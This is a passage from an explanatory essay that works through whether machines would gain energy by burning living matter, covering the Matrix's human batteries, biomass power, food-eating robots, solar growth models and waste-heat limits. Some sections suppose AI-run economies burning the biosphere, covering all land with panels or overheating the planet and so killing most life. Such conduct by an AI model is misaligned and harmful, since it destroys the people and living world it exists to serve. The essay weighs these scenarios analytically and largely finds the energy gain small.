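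The IPCC gives a much smaller number for fusion, 5 × 10²⁷ joules. Its note about handling tritium suggests that the limit is lithium. Deuterium fuses most easily with tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen that engineers have to make from lithium, and usable lithium is far scarcer than deuterium. At the present rate of energy use, the IPCC's figure would last about 8 million years. The textbook chapter *A Survey of Long-Term Energy Resources* similarly predicts that deuterium will supply civilisation for millions of years. Nobody has yet built a fusion power station, so a machine would have to work out how to build one before it could use the energy in the bottom row of the table, whereas it could burn wood straight away.

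### Flows

A flow has no total, so the useful comparison is how long it takes to deliver 2.2 × 10²² joules.

| Flow | Average power, TW | Time to match living matter |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 0.00006 seconds |
| Sunlight that the Earth absorbs | 122,000 | 2 days |
| Plant growth, land and sea | 127 | 5½ years |
| Heat from the Earth's interior | 47 | 15 years |
| Wind, usable part | 19 | 37 years |
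| Rivers, usable part | 2 | 350 years |

The figures for wind and rivers are the IPCC's estimates of what people could use, converted into watts. The winds carry far more in total, perhaps 1,000 TW, but most of it is out of reach or would fade if too many turbines drew on it. The figure for the Earth's interior includes all the heat that leaks out through the surface. That heat amounts to less than a tenth of a watt per square metre, and most of it is at too low a temperature to yield much work.

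Plant growth here means the net amount, after subtracting what plants use to stay alive. Growth of 50 billion tonnes of carbon a year on land and the same amount at sea, at 40 million joules per kilogram of carbon, is equivalent to 127 TW. Schramski and colleagues' figure of 2 × 10²¹ joules a year is about half that, which fits the land alone. Some published figures are lower because of how they convert carbon to energy. *Electrical energy storage with engineered biological systems* gives 38 TW for land plants from 60 billion tonnes of carbon, which implies only 20 million joules per kilogram. That is right for dry plant matter but half the correct value for carbon. Clamons's conversion gives about a sixth of the energy that burning the same carbon as glucose would release, which looks like a mistake.

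Even at 127 TW, plants and plankton store only about a thousandth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Clamons explains that they seldom lack light, but desert plants run out of water, and plankton run out of iron and other nutrients. Solar panels need no water or nutrients to run. A panel that converts 20% of the light produces about 34 watts per square metre in average sunlight, while land plants store 0.4 watts per square metre. Panels on a little over 1% of the land would therefore match everything that land plants store. Casey Handmer, who reviewed Clamons's article, similarly puts the advantage of panels at about a hundredfold.

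*How does the Earth system generate and maintain thermodynamic disequilibrium* estimates that people already appropriate about 30 TW of plant growth, a good share of the total and more than the 20 TW of primary energy they use. The paper counts free energy, the part that can do work, instead of total energy, and life accounts for a much larger share on that basis. Most sunlight turns directly into mild warmth at the surface, from which an engine could get very little work, while plants store their small share in a form that can yield nearly all of it as work. Living matter is therefore a high-quality store of energy, but a solar panel captures light before it turns into warmth and produces electricity, which is of equally high quality.

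The darkened sky of *The Matrix* would make the top two rows of the table unavailable on the ground. It would also stop plant growth and, before long, the wind and the rivers. The machines would still have the heat of the Earth's interior and the stocks, including coal, uranium and seawater. Living matter would be a poor choice among these because it would not grow back once burned. Claim 1 therefore fails even in the scenario the film invents to support it, unless the machines could use only food as fuel.

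### If matter itself were the fuel

Burning rearranges atoms but does not change their nuclei. A kilogram of any matter has a mass-energy of 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, the figure Lloyd used for his "ultimate laptop". This is over four billion times the energy released by burning a kilogram of dry wood. A machine that could turn matter entirely into energy would get the same amount from a kilogram of flesh as from a kilogram of granite. Converting about 240 tonnes of gravel this way would release as much energy as burning every living thing, and converting a 70-kilogram boulder would release about as much as burning every human body.

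No known process comes close to converting all of an object's mass into energy on a useful scale. According to the figures in *Life's Energy and Information*, the most powerful bomb ever tested, a Soviet hydrogen bomb weighing 26.5 tonnes, converted only 2.65 kilograms of its mass. Antimatter would convert completely with ordinary matter, but making it would take at least as much energy as it later gives back.

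Fusion lies in between, and the energy it releases does depend on the kind of matter. Hydrogen releases the most energy when it fuses, and living things contain far more of it than granite does, mainly in their water. But the oceans hold hundreds of thousands of times as much hydrogen as all living things, in liquid water.

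## Turning living matter into electricity

About a quarter of the energy in a tree could reach a data centre as electricity. The comparisons so far counted all the heat that living matter releases when it burns, but a computer needs electricity, and every step between the forest and the chip loses some energy.

### From forest to chip

Freshly cut wood is about half water, so each tonne of dry wood leaves the forest with roughly a tonne of water. The table gives typical energy values, in billions of joules (GJ), for one tonne of dry wood sent to a large modern power station 100 kilometres away.

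| Step | Lost | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Dry wood in the tree | | 19.0 |
| Cutting, chipping and hauling | 0.5 | 18.5 |
| Evaporating the water | 2.6 | 15.9 |
| Hot chimney gases and unburnt wood | 1.6 | 14.3 |
| Turbine and generator | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| The power station's own pumps and fans | 0.5 | 5.2 |
| Power lines | 0.3 | 4.9 |

The harvester, the chipper and the truck burn about 14 litres of diesel, which makes little difference. Evaporating the water in the wood takes more energy. Each kilogram of water takes 2.6 million joules to bring to the boil and turn into steam, and that heat escapes up the chimney. Stacking the logs outdoors for a summer can remove half the water or more without using fuel.

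The turbine loses more than all the other steps together. Steam enters it at about 540 °C and condenses at about 30 °C, or 813 and 303 kelvin, so an ideal engine could turn

1 − 303/813 = 63%

of the heat into work. A real turbine converts about 40%. Much of the heat enters the water at lower temperatures, before it becomes hot steam, and friction and leaks take a further share. Small power stations use cooler steam and might deliver only 15 to 20% of the wood's energy.

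The 4.9 GJ left at the end is 26% of the original energy, or about 1,360 kilowatt-hours. Cooling, lighting and power supply in the data centre use about a quarter of that, as they would with electricity from any source. The calculation also assumes that the machine collects whole trees, although loggers usually leave the roots and many of the branches.

A one-gigawatt data centre would need about 17,600 tonnes of dry wood a day. A dense forest with 20 kilograms of carbon per square metre has about 400 tonnes of dry wood per hectare, so fuelling the data centre would require clearing 44 hectares a day, or 160 square kilometres a year. All the plants on Earth, burned this way, would run the data centres of 2025 for about 2,700 years. If all living matter could be converted into electricity without losses, it could run them for more than 12,000 years.

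### Animal bodies as fuel

Animals contain even more water than fresh wood. Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2006), in *Energetically autonomous robots*, dried and burned houseflies to measure their energy content. A fly weighs about 0.02 grams, four fifths of it water. The rest releases 88 joules when burned. Boiling off the water would take 42 joules, nearly half of that energy.

A human body is a better fuel because it contains more fat. The 70-kilogram adult in the earlier estimate contains about 800 million joules and 42 kilograms of water. Evaporating the water takes 109 million joules, or 14%, the same share as for fresh wood. After the power station's other losses, about 215 million joules would reach a data centre. That is 60 kilowatt-hours, enough to run one H100 chip and its share of the building for a day and a half. A square metre of solar panel produces as much in about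 ten weeks of average sunlight. If everyone alive were an adult of this build, their bodies would power the world's data centres for about a year at their 2025 rate of consumption.

In practice, the energy balance is less favourable than in this calculation. A crematorium has to heat its furnace and keep the exhaust gases hot enough to burn cleanly, which can take about as much energy from fuel gas as the body contains. A power station that ran continuously would waste less energy, but it would probably still need dried fuel. British power stations burned meat and bone meal after the outbreak of mad cow disease, but rendering plants had already boiled off the water and removed much of the fat. The purpose was to destroy the meal safely, with electricity as a by-product.

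### The human battery

The machines in *The Matrix* keep people alive and use their body heat. In the scene transcribed in Library of Social Science's *The Matrix (1999)*, the rebel leader Morpheus claims that a person produces more than 25,000 BTUs of heat and more electricity than a 120-volt battery. He says that this and "a form of fusion" give the machines all the energy they need.

The voltage doesn't show how much energy is available, since a spark from a carpet can reach thousands of volts and do no more than sting. A BTU, or British thermal unit, is about 1,055 joules, so 25,000 BTUs are about 26 million joules. Morpheus doesn't say how long a body takes to produce that much heat. A resting body gives off about 100 watts, or 8.6 million joules a day, so it would take about three days. Wheeler (2017), in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?*, quotes an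 estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 BTUs a day, or 73 to 122 watts.

Very little of this heat can become work, because the body is only slightly warmer than its surroundings. For a body at 37 °C (310 kelvin) in a room at 20 °C (293 kelvin), even an ideal engine could convert only

1 − 293/310 = 5.5%

of it. One person would therefore supply at most 5.5 watts. Everyone alive would supply 46 gigawatts, less than the world's data centres used in 2025, and would need 830 gigawatts of food in return.

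The machines would do better to burn the food than to feed it to people. A resting person eats about 2,000 kilocalories a day. If that food were dry, the power station described above could turn it into about 33 watts of electricity.

Pedalling a generator would also yield more electricity than harvesting body heat. Muscles turn roughly a quarter of the energy they use into work. A prisoner who pedalled at 75 watts for eight hours a day would need about twice as much food as one at rest, and would return an eighth of the food's energy as work.

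| Use of 100 watts of food | Useful power |
|---|---|
| Body heat through an ideal engine, room at 20 °C | 5.5 W |
| Pedalling eight hours a day | 12.5 W |
| Burning the food in a power station | 33 W |

The darkened sky would make the surroundings colder, so an engine could convert more of the captives' body heat into electricity. At −50 °C an ideal engine could convert 28% of it, close to what a real power station would get by burning the food. But no crops would grow, and Game Rant points out that the machines could not then feed their captives. Morpheus mentions that the machines liquefy the dead and feed them to the living. One body holds enough energy to feed a resting person for about 93 days, so over a 70-year life the dead could supply about a third of 1% of the food. The machines would presumably use fusion power to make the rest, and would then recover a few per cent of that energy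 from the heat of their captives' skin.

Wheeler accepts that people make a terrible power source but uses the plot to explain why the machines keep them. In the third film, the machines' law requires every program to have a purpose or be deleted. Wheeler suggests that the machines gave people a purpose, as batteries, to avoid having to kill them, which some machines would have refused to do. This is a fan's theory, but a machine could keep people in pods for reasons unrelated to its energy supply.

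### Did an earlier draft use brains as processors?

Many fans believe that the machines originally used human brains for computing, and that the studio switched to batteries because it thought audiences would not understand. Game Rant reports that the Wachowskis, who wrote and directed the film, have said they planned a neural network, but it cites no interview or script. Wheeler calls the story "persistent rumors". Slaughter Free America's *Animals in The Matrix* describes a long online search that found no evidence for it.

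A version of the idea appears in "Goliath", a short story that Neil Gaiman wrote for the film's website after reading the script, according to Dynamic Subspace's *Neil Gaiman's "Goliath"*. Matrix Resolutions' *Matrix Comics* quotes the story's narrator, who believes that people are "central processing units or just cheap memory chips" for a computer the size of the world. The rumour may well have begun with this story. Gaiman may also have found the idea in the script, but nobody seems to have produced a draft that contains it. Bill Pope, the film's cinematographer, explained the plot to American Cinematographer in terms of batteries and BTUs.

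Processors would have made more sense than batteries, though the machines would still have had to find the food.

### Robots that eat

Engineers have built small machines that run on organic matter. Most came from Bristol, England, where the aim was a robot that could work unattended in places without sunlight, such as sewers. An early one, SlugBot, hunted slugs. According to edie, it was to deliver them to a separate digester, which would turn them into biogas for a fuel cell that would charge the robot's batteries.

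The later EcoBots digested their food on board, in microbial fuel cells. Each cell has an oxygen-free chamber of bacteria. The bacteria break down food and pass electrons to an electrode, and the electrons flow through the robot's circuits to a second electrode in contact with air. Hydrogen ions cross a membrane to the second electrode, where they combine with the electrons and oxygen to form water. The cells don't use a heat engine, so the temperature limit on turbines doesn't apply. The food can also stay wet, which avoids the energy loss from drying.

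EcoBot-I ran on sugar, as Ieropoulos, Melhuish and Greenman (2004) reported. EcoBot-II ate unprocessed food. It had eight cells filled with bacteria from sewage sludge, and Melhuish and colleagues put one dead fly in each. The robot stored charge until it had enough for a short burst of activity, then crept towards a light, measured the temperature and sent the reading by radio. In its endurance runs it covered about two metres in 11 days. (The paper gives the interval between bursts as 14 minutes, but its own results list 150 moves in 264 hours, or one every hour and three quarters.)

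Each cell produced about 20 millionths of a watt. In bench tests lasting 27 days, cells supplied with flies and air converted an average of 16% of the food's energy into electricity. Cells supplied with rotten peach converted 35%, but they used the chemical ferricyanide in place of air, and ferricyanide runs out. The yield was far lower on the robot itself. In one endurance run, it converted 1.4% of the 701 joules in eight flies, which gave it 9.5 joules, enough to lift an apple nine or ten metres.

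Powering an H100 chip, which draws 700 watts, would take 35 million of these cells, weighing 2,700 tonnes in total. Even at the 16% efficiency reached in the bench tests, the cells would consume 50 flies a second. Their low power for their size is a more serious obstacle than their efficiency, which is not much worse than that of a small wood-burning power station.

*EcoBot-III*, by Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, describes a successor that collects its own food and water and gets rid of its own waste. It had 48 smaller cells and ran for seven days in an enclosure. In 2015 a Bristol team demonstrated Row-bot, which paddles on water and feeds on the organic matter it takes in. In 2024 a group at Binghamton University in New York reported a bacteria-powered device that produces nearly a thousandth of a watt, for a robot that skims across water. These machines could be useful as remote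 sensors, but their power is many thousands of times too low for an AI chip.

### EATR and the corpses

The Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot, or EATR, was a much more ambitious project. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, funded a company called Robotic Technology to design a vehicle that would gather plant matter on long missions and burn it to power a steam engine from another company, Cyclone Power Technologies. The designers expected it to travel 100 miles (161 kilometres) on 150 pounds (68 kilograms) of vegetation. If the vegetation were as dry as firewood, it would contain about a billion joules, nearly three times the energy a family car uses from petrol over the same distance.

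In July 2009 Cyclone announced that it had finished the first stage of developing the engine. Popular Science's *Cyclone Biomass Engine Takes Next Step in Powering DARPA’s EATR Bot* (2009) reported that the engine would let a robot feed on "grass, furniture, and dead bodies", and other outlets ran similar stories. The Register (2009) thought the mistake was understandable, because the project's description of finding biomass in the environment was vague.

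The companies replied with a press release calling the robot "strictly vegetarian" (reproduced in Opinio Juris' *Don’t Worry, the Biomass-Eating Robot Will be Vegetarian*, 2009). Cyclone added that desecrating the dead is a war crime. "Strictly" was an exaggeration, since the project's overview had listed chicken fat among the possible fuels. But nobody had planned to use corpses, and the robot did not yet exist. Scientific American's *Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist* described the hard part as still to come. No complete foraging vehicle appears to have followed.

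A steam engine heated from outside can run on anything that burns, so EATR could have run on animal flesh as well as plants. Its choice of fuel would have depended on its instructions and on what was easy to collect. Dry twigs would have been much easier to burn in a small furnace than a body that is 60% water.

### Crops or panels on the same land

A machine that relied on plants for a lasting energy supply would have to grow them. The best plants, in the best conditions and at the peak of their growth, store about 1% of the light that falls on them, according to Casey Handmer's notes on Clamons's article. Clamons gives a theoretical maximum of about 10%, but that counts only the light a plant absorbs. Over a year, a crop also loses the light that falls on bare soil and in winter. Ordinary solar panels convert about 20% of the light that reaches them into electricity, and the best commercial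 ones convert a little more.

Britain allows a fair comparison because it has long records for both crops and solar panels. Miscanthus, a tall grass grown for fuel, yields around 12 tonnes of dry matter per hectare each year. That is 0.72 watts per square metre, or about 0.7% of the sunlight that falls on the field. After the losses between field and data centre, 0.19 watts remain as electricity. A solar farm on the same land produces about 5 watts per square metre, about 26 times as much, even though its panels cover only part of the ground. Panels placed edge to edge would yield over 100 times as much as the grass.

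A steady gigawatt would take about 5,300 square kilometres of miscanthus, an area the size of the English county of Norfolk, or about 200 square kilometres of solar farm. Wood and grass have the advantage that they can be stored and burned at night or in winter, whereas a solar farm needs batteries or another source of power to cover the gaps. Storage adds cost and some losses, but nothing close to the factor of 26 between the two areas.

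Clamons estimates that the world's solar panels already generate about 240 gigawatts of electricity on average, more than four times the 55 gigawatts its data centres use.

### Data centres that run on wood

Biomass, including waste, generates a little over 2% of the world's electricity. If data centres drew on the average global mix, about 11 of the 485 terawatt-hours they used in 2025 came from biomass, an average of 1.3 gigawatts. The true figure depends on their local grids and could be well above or below this.

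The largest project that would link the two is at Drax, a former coal power station in Yorkshire. It now burns wood pellets, many of them from North America, and can generate about 2.6 gigawatts. In late 2025 its owner announced plans for a 100-megawatt data centre on the site, perhaps as early as 2027, which could grow to more than a gigawatt after 2031. The site already has land, cooling equipment, transformers and a grid connection, which new data centres often wait years to get. The company also needs customers, because from 2027 the British government will subsidise its wood-burning units for only about a quarter of their possible output.

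Carbon accounting is another reason to choose wood. A regrowing forest takes up the carbon dioxide released by burning its wood, though this can take decades, and critics dispute how much of the benefit is real. If a power station captures the carbon dioxide and stores it underground, it can sell the removal as a credit. Microsoft has agreed to buy credits for more than three million tonnes from a biomass plant in Stockholm to offset its own emissions. An AI that didn't care about the climate or subsidies would have neither reason to burn wood, though it might still value a power station that was already connected.

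## Whether living matter would help a machine economy grow faster

A store of fuel is most useful when other energy is scarce. A machine economy that started with few power stations could burn the forests once, use the energy to build solar panels, and reach a given size sooner than it would on sunlight alone. This is the strongest energy argument for taking living matter, and it supports claim 2, that a machine would gain by doing so. How much it would gain depends mainly on how fast the economy could grow without the forests.

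### Energy payback time

Building an energy source takes energy. The source's energy payback time is how long it must run to produce that much energy again. Suppose a solar panel took 2.5 billion joules to make and install, and averages 80 watts over day and night. It repays its energy in

2.5 × 10⁹ joules ÷ 80 watts = 31 million seconds

or about a year.

The payback time *T* limits growth, because new panels need energy from the existing ones. An economy with power *P* that spends all of it on new panels adds *P*/*T* watts every second. Its power grows exponentially, as e^(*t*/*T*), and doubles every *T* ln 2, or about 0.69 *T*. With a payback time of a year, doubling would take at least about eight months, and longer in practice because the economy also needs energy for other things.

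### An economy without workers

The most detailed estimates come from Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) summarises his calculations about what would happen after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He expects AGI to be able to operate robots, so an economy could manufacture its own workers.

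Binder uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. For example, an aluminium smelter buys ore and electricity, and an aircraft factory buys aluminium. In his calculation, he replaced the workers in every industry with robots and computers, then worked out how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. With the production methods of 2017, it could double roughly every year. Making the robots and chips ten times more expensive barely changed the result. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it would have no workers to run the extra factories, so people consume about four-fifths of its output instead of reinvesting it.

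Energy limits this growth more than any other major industry does. If the economy gave up fossil fuels and ran on solar power built by present methods, its electricity supply would have a payback time of about 1.6 years. Even with factories running almost nonstop, Binder's model economy could then grow at a rate of at most 0.48 per year, doubling every 17 months.

A machine economy would also take time to get going. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* starts from the actual US economy, which makes plenty of consumer goods but few machine tools. In its calculation, energy output takes about four years to double for the first time and about two more to double again. By the same calculation, machines that took apart existing buildings and equipment, worth roughly $50 trillion, and reused the components would save a few months at most, even if they could recover everything. Most of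 that capital is either in use or of the wrong kind, such as housing. A forest is also a large stock that the machines could use only once, and its value similarly depends on whether they are short of energy.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, reached a similar figure by two rougher methods. In the first, US factories produce about half the value of their buildings and machines each year, so they would need two years to replace themselves, or perhaps one if AI ran them better. In the second, a humanoid robot that cost $100,000 to build and did $240,000 of work a year would earn back its cost in five months, but allowing for new factories raises the estimate to about a year. The note's main text puts the first doublings at "on the order of a year", while its appendix ends with "a few years".

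Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. They guess that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. They use animals as a guide to the eventual maximum, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These comparisons show that matter can copy itself that fast, but rats find their food ready-made, while a robot economy would have to build its own steelworks. Forethought describes the note as rough and says it is less confident than usual in the conclusions. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill return to the case for weekly doublings and to the limits that natural resources might set.

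### A power system that lasts a year

Later in the series, Binder asks how fast the energy supply could grow if engineers designed it for growth instead of long life. Most of the mass of a present-day solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years of weather. An economy that doubles every few weeks has little use for panels that last that long.

His panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Machines would roll it out on the ground and staple it down. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light well. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. In a sunny place, the film would generate 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Batteries made from iron ore would store electricity for the night, and aluminium lines would carry it 1,000 kilometres.

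By Binder's estimate, building this system takes 0.90 million joules for each watt it delivers on average. The panels account for 0.15 million and the batteries for 0.17 million, while cables, converters and power lines take the remaining 0.57 million. The payback time is

900,000 joules per watt ÷ 86,400 seconds per day = 10.4 days

Without storage or long lines it would be less than two days.

A payback time of 10.4 days allows the power supply to double in about a week. But the factories that make the film, smelt the aluminium and assemble the batteries also take energy to build, and in a fast-growing economy they are always too new to have returned much of it. Counting this energy lengthens the doubling time to 13 days. The energy used to build a factory also produces nothing until the factory is finished. These delays bring the doubling time to 16 days, or about ten if the machines use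 the power where they produce it.

### How far to trust the 16 days

The 16-day doubling time is a lower limit set by energy, given 1,000 kilometres of power lines, and not a forecast. It assumes abundant robot labour and several things that nobody has yet done at scale. Perovskite panels of this type are not in mass production. One of the battery's catalysts has lasted for hundreds of hours in tests but needs to last a year. Anthropic's AI model Claude helped with the design and estimated the size and construction time of the factories. For the same output, most of the factories that matter are only one to six times lighter than their present-day equivalents, but the delivery fleet is 19 times lighter. With as much machinery as today's industries use, the doubling time would still be only about a month.

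Other industries could easily be slower. Vehicles, robots and chips have long supply chains, and Binder doesn't estimate their limits in the same detail. He doubts that chip factories would limit overall growth, though some readers of the series expect them to. He reasons that chips would be a small part of total capital and that higher output from the industry could make up for its long lead times.

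Critics also question whether such growth will happen. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview on an online forum, thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said "very little about its likelihood". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* predicts that AI will speed up technical progress, but its forecast differs "by orders of magnitude" from forecasts of explosive growth. It criticizes Davidson, the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and the growth theory they use. Binder avoids part of that dispute by counting physical output and assuming no new inventions. He accepts that regulation and slow adoption could delay growth, but he thinks some country would eventually allow it.

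Grilo's criticism is fair, but the value of burning forests is a narrower question that can be answered for both a fast economy and a slow one without deciding which is more likely.

### Spending the biosphere on solar panels

Living matter holds about 2.2 × 10²² joules. At 30% efficiency, a little better than the wood-burning chain from forest to data centre, it would yield 6.6 × 10²¹ joules of electricity. At 0.9 million joules per watt, that could build 7,300 terawatts of Binder's solar power system. Covering all the world's land at 40 watts per square metre would take about 6,000 terawatts, so the biosphere could in principle supply enough energy to build the panels.

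Growth alone would also reach 6,000 terawatts. The world generates an average of 3.6 terawatts of electricity, so this would take about 11 doublings. That is under six months if each doubling takes 16 days, or about 15 years at a growth rate of 0.48 a year.

Energy from the biosphere would build much less generating capacity with present panels. An energy payback time of 1.6 years means that each watt takes about 49 million joules to build, so the same 6.6 × 10²¹ joules would add about 130 terawatts.

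Suppose machines could turn a usable stock of energy *E* into panels at once. It would add *E*/*T* watts to the *P* they already had. An economy growing at a rate *g* would have needed a time

*t* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *E*/*PT*)

to get there by itself, and that is the most time the stock can save. Fast growth makes the saving smaller, because the economy would soon have had the extra power anyway.

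| | Present solar methods | Binder's film, with storage and 1,000 km lines |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to build one watt | 49 million J | 0.9 million J |
| Doubling time | 17 months | 16 days |
| Growth from 3.6 to 6,000 TW | 15 years | under 6 months |
| Solar power the biosphere could build | 130 TW | enough to cover all land |
| Most time it could save | 7½ years | under 6 months |
| Most it could save if machines also burned fossil fuels | 11 months | nothing |

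The figure of 0.9 million joules excludes the energy needed for the factories. Including it roughly doubles the energy per watt when growth is this fast, so the biosphere would supply enough energy to cover about half the land. Covering the other half would take one more doubling, or 16 days.

Seven and a half years is a substantial saving, and a machine that wanted to grow quickly might value it, but the saving would be that large only if energy were all the economy lacked. When Binder made energy completely free in his model of present industry, the growth rate rose only to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel became the bottleneck. At that rate, building the 130 terawatts would still take nearly two and a half years, which reduces the saving to about five years.

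Most of that benefit would come from the first trees used. By the same formula, and again ignoring other bottlenecks, the first tenth of the biosphere would save a little over three years with present solar methods, while the last tenth would save less than three months. An economy that had covered the land with solar panels would produce as much electricity in 13 days as the whole biosphere could have supplied.

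### Coal would give the same boost

Fossil fuels, in the last row of the table, change the argument most. Those that people can profitably recover hold up to 4 × 10²² joules, nearly twice the energy in living matter. Burned at the same 30% efficiency, they could supply the energy for Binder's design on all the world's land, so living matter would add nothing. With present solar methods, using living matter as well as these fuels would save 11 months. On the larger estimate of fossil fuels, which includes potential reserves, it would save two or three months.

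Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown several times larger, but says that climate effects would limit the burning of coal and gas long before supply did. An AI that did not care about the climate would ignore that limit, while one that did would have much the same reason to leave the forests standing.

Besides serving as fuel, wood could supply carbon for the film in Binder's design, which is mostly plastic. Covering all land would take about 22 billion tonnes of carbon. That is 4% of the carbon in living things, but coal, oil and gas reserves contain far more than the film needs. Caesium and copper would run short much sooner. Panels on all land would need about 100 times the known reserves of caesium and more than three times the identified copper, so the design would have to change well before it covered the planet.

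### Harvesting machines and power stations

The formula assumes the forest can be turned into electricity immediately. A machine economy would first need harvesters, trucks and power stations, which take energy and time to build.

The smallest case is a one-gigawatt site. Doubling it with Binder's design takes 9 × 10¹⁴ joules, which could come from about 160,000 tonnes of dry wood, or four square kilometres of dense forest. That much wood is easy to find, but the site could double without it in 16 days, and burning it in that time would require a 650-megawatt power station. The boost might be worth having if a suitable station already stood nearby. Otherwise, the machines would have to build one faster than they could build the panels.

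They would save little energy by doing so. A conventional coal-fired station contains very roughly 50 to 100 kilograms of steel per kilowatt. Making that steel would take 0.65 to 1.3 million joules per watt at Binder's figure of 13 million joules per kilogram, about the same as building his complete solar power system. Engineers could no doubt design a lighter boiler too, and Binder estimates that fossil-fuel power could also recover the energy used to build it in days to weeks at the physical minimum. But a boiler needs a constant supply of wood, unlike a solar panel, which needs only light.

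The machines would have to burn the whole biosphere in under six months to finish before spreading solar panels covered the land anyway. Their power stations would need to generate about 450 terawatts, over 120 times the world's present electricity output. Foresters now cut about 2 billion tonnes of wood a year, measured dry. The world's plants come to some 900 billion tonnes, so the machines would have to harvest about 900 times as fast as foresters do now. An industry able to build that many harvesters and boilers so quickly could have used the same effort to build solar panels.

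An economy that grows more slowly has more time to burn the forests but also fewer machines. To burn them all in two and a half years, it would need nearly 90 terawatts of wood-burning power stations, about 24 times the world's current electricity generation. Burning a small share of the forests near existing power stations is far more realistic and would provide much of the benefit. The wood would compete with coal for the same boilers.

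One exception is wood that the machines have already cut for another reason. If they cleared a forest to make room for panels, they would have done most of the work of harvesting it, and burning the wood near the site might then be worthwhile. The fuel would be a by-product of taking the land (claim 3).

### Where AI companies look for power

AI companies in 2026 face a small version of the same problem, because they want more electricity than the grid can quickly supply. They have mostly turned to natural gas. Gas turbines can stand next to a data centre and run before it has a full grid connection, as xAI's did in Memphis. In 2025, regulators approved three gas-fired plants for Meta's data centre in Louisiana, with a combined capacity of about 2.3 gigawatts.

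Nuclear power takes longer. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner closed in 2019 and plans to restart. Google signed a deal the same year for up to 500 megawatts from small reactors that Kairos Power has yet to build, with deliveries running to 2035. The companies also buy a great deal of solar and wind power, and Microsoft's 2024 agreement with the investment firm Brookfield covers more than 10 gigawatts of new renewable capacity. Such plans include wood mainly where a power station already burns it, as at Drax.

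Some companies want to put computers in orbit. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for solar-powered satellites that carry its AI chips, with two prototypes due by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX applied for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. The attraction is steady sunlight. Above the atmosphere, a panel that always faces the Sun receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, eight times the average at ground level. An orbital data centre also needs no land, but it has to radiate away all its heat, because there is no air or water to carry it off.

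Launching a satellite adds to the time before it yields a net gain in energy. Suppose a rocket burns 1,000 tonnes of methane to put 100 tonnes into orbit, roughly what SpaceX intends for its Starship. The fuel then supplies 500 million joules per kilogram launched. If each kilogram of satellite supplies 50 watts, it takes nearly four months to generate as much energy as the launch fuel contained. That delay may suit a company waiting years for a grid connection, but an economy that could double its power supply every 16 days on the ground would have good reason to use up the available land first.

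## Heat, land and sunlight: how machines could destroy life without using it as fuel

Machines that covered the land with solar panels would kill most of what grows there, even if they never burned any of it. This is claim 3, in which life dies because machines take something other than living matter. Machines could also kill by warming the planet with their waste heat, or by collecting sunlight before it reached the Earth.

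### How much heat the Earth can shed

The Earth loses heat almost entirely by radiating infrared light into space. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a dark surface at absolute temperature *T* radiates

*j* = *σT*⁴

watts per square metre, where *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Radiation rises steeply with temperature, so a planet that receives extra heat warms up only until it radiates the extra away.

The Earth absorbs about 239 watts of sunlight per square metre of its surface. A planet without greenhouse gases would radiate that much at 255 kelvin (−18 °C). The real average is about 288 kelvin (15 °C), because greenhouse gases stop part of the ground's radiation from escaping. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, assume that the share that escapes, *τ*, stays the same as the planet warms. If machines release an extra *Q* watts per square metre, then

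239 + *Q* = *τσT*⁴

Without the machines, 239 = *τσ* × 288⁴. Dividing the first equation by the second removes *τ*:

*T* = 288 × (1 + *Q*/239)^(1/4)

Temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat radiated, so 1% more heat raises it by only a quarter of 1%, or 0.7 kelvin. That is about 0.3 kelvin of surface warming for each of the first few extra watts per square metre.

| Warming | Extra heat per square metre | Total extra heat | Compared with present energy use |
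|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K | 3.3 W | 1,700 TW | 85 times |
| 6 K | 21 W | 10,500 TW | 520 times |
| 10 K | 35 W | 17,800 TW | 890 times |
| 42 K | 173 W | 88,000 TW | 4,400 times |
| 85 K | 434 W | 221,000 TW | 11,000 times |

Balbi and Lingam chose 6 kelvin of warming as a danger point for life because most of the web of life collapses at that level in models where each extinction causes others. At about 12 kelvin, heat stress alone would make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people and other mammals. At 42 kelvin, water vapour rises high enough for the planet to start losing its water to space. In the last row, the average surface temperature reaches 100 °C, the boiling point of water.

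Human energy use adds 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, which warms the Earth by about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases people have added to the atmosphere trap 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much. The carbon dioxide from a coal-powered machine economy would therefore do far more harm than its waste heat.

The formula probably underestimates the warming. Balbi and Lingam compared it with climate simulations of the waste heat that the United States and western Europe might release in 2100. The formula gave 0.36 kelvin of regional warming, and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54. The gap could be larger over the whole planet, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground. Climate scientists expect a doubling of carbon dioxide, which traps about 4 watts per square metre, to cause roughly 3 kelvin of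 warming, two and a half times what the formula gives. If waste heat worked the same way, about 700 terawatts would be enough to warm the planet by 1 kelvin.

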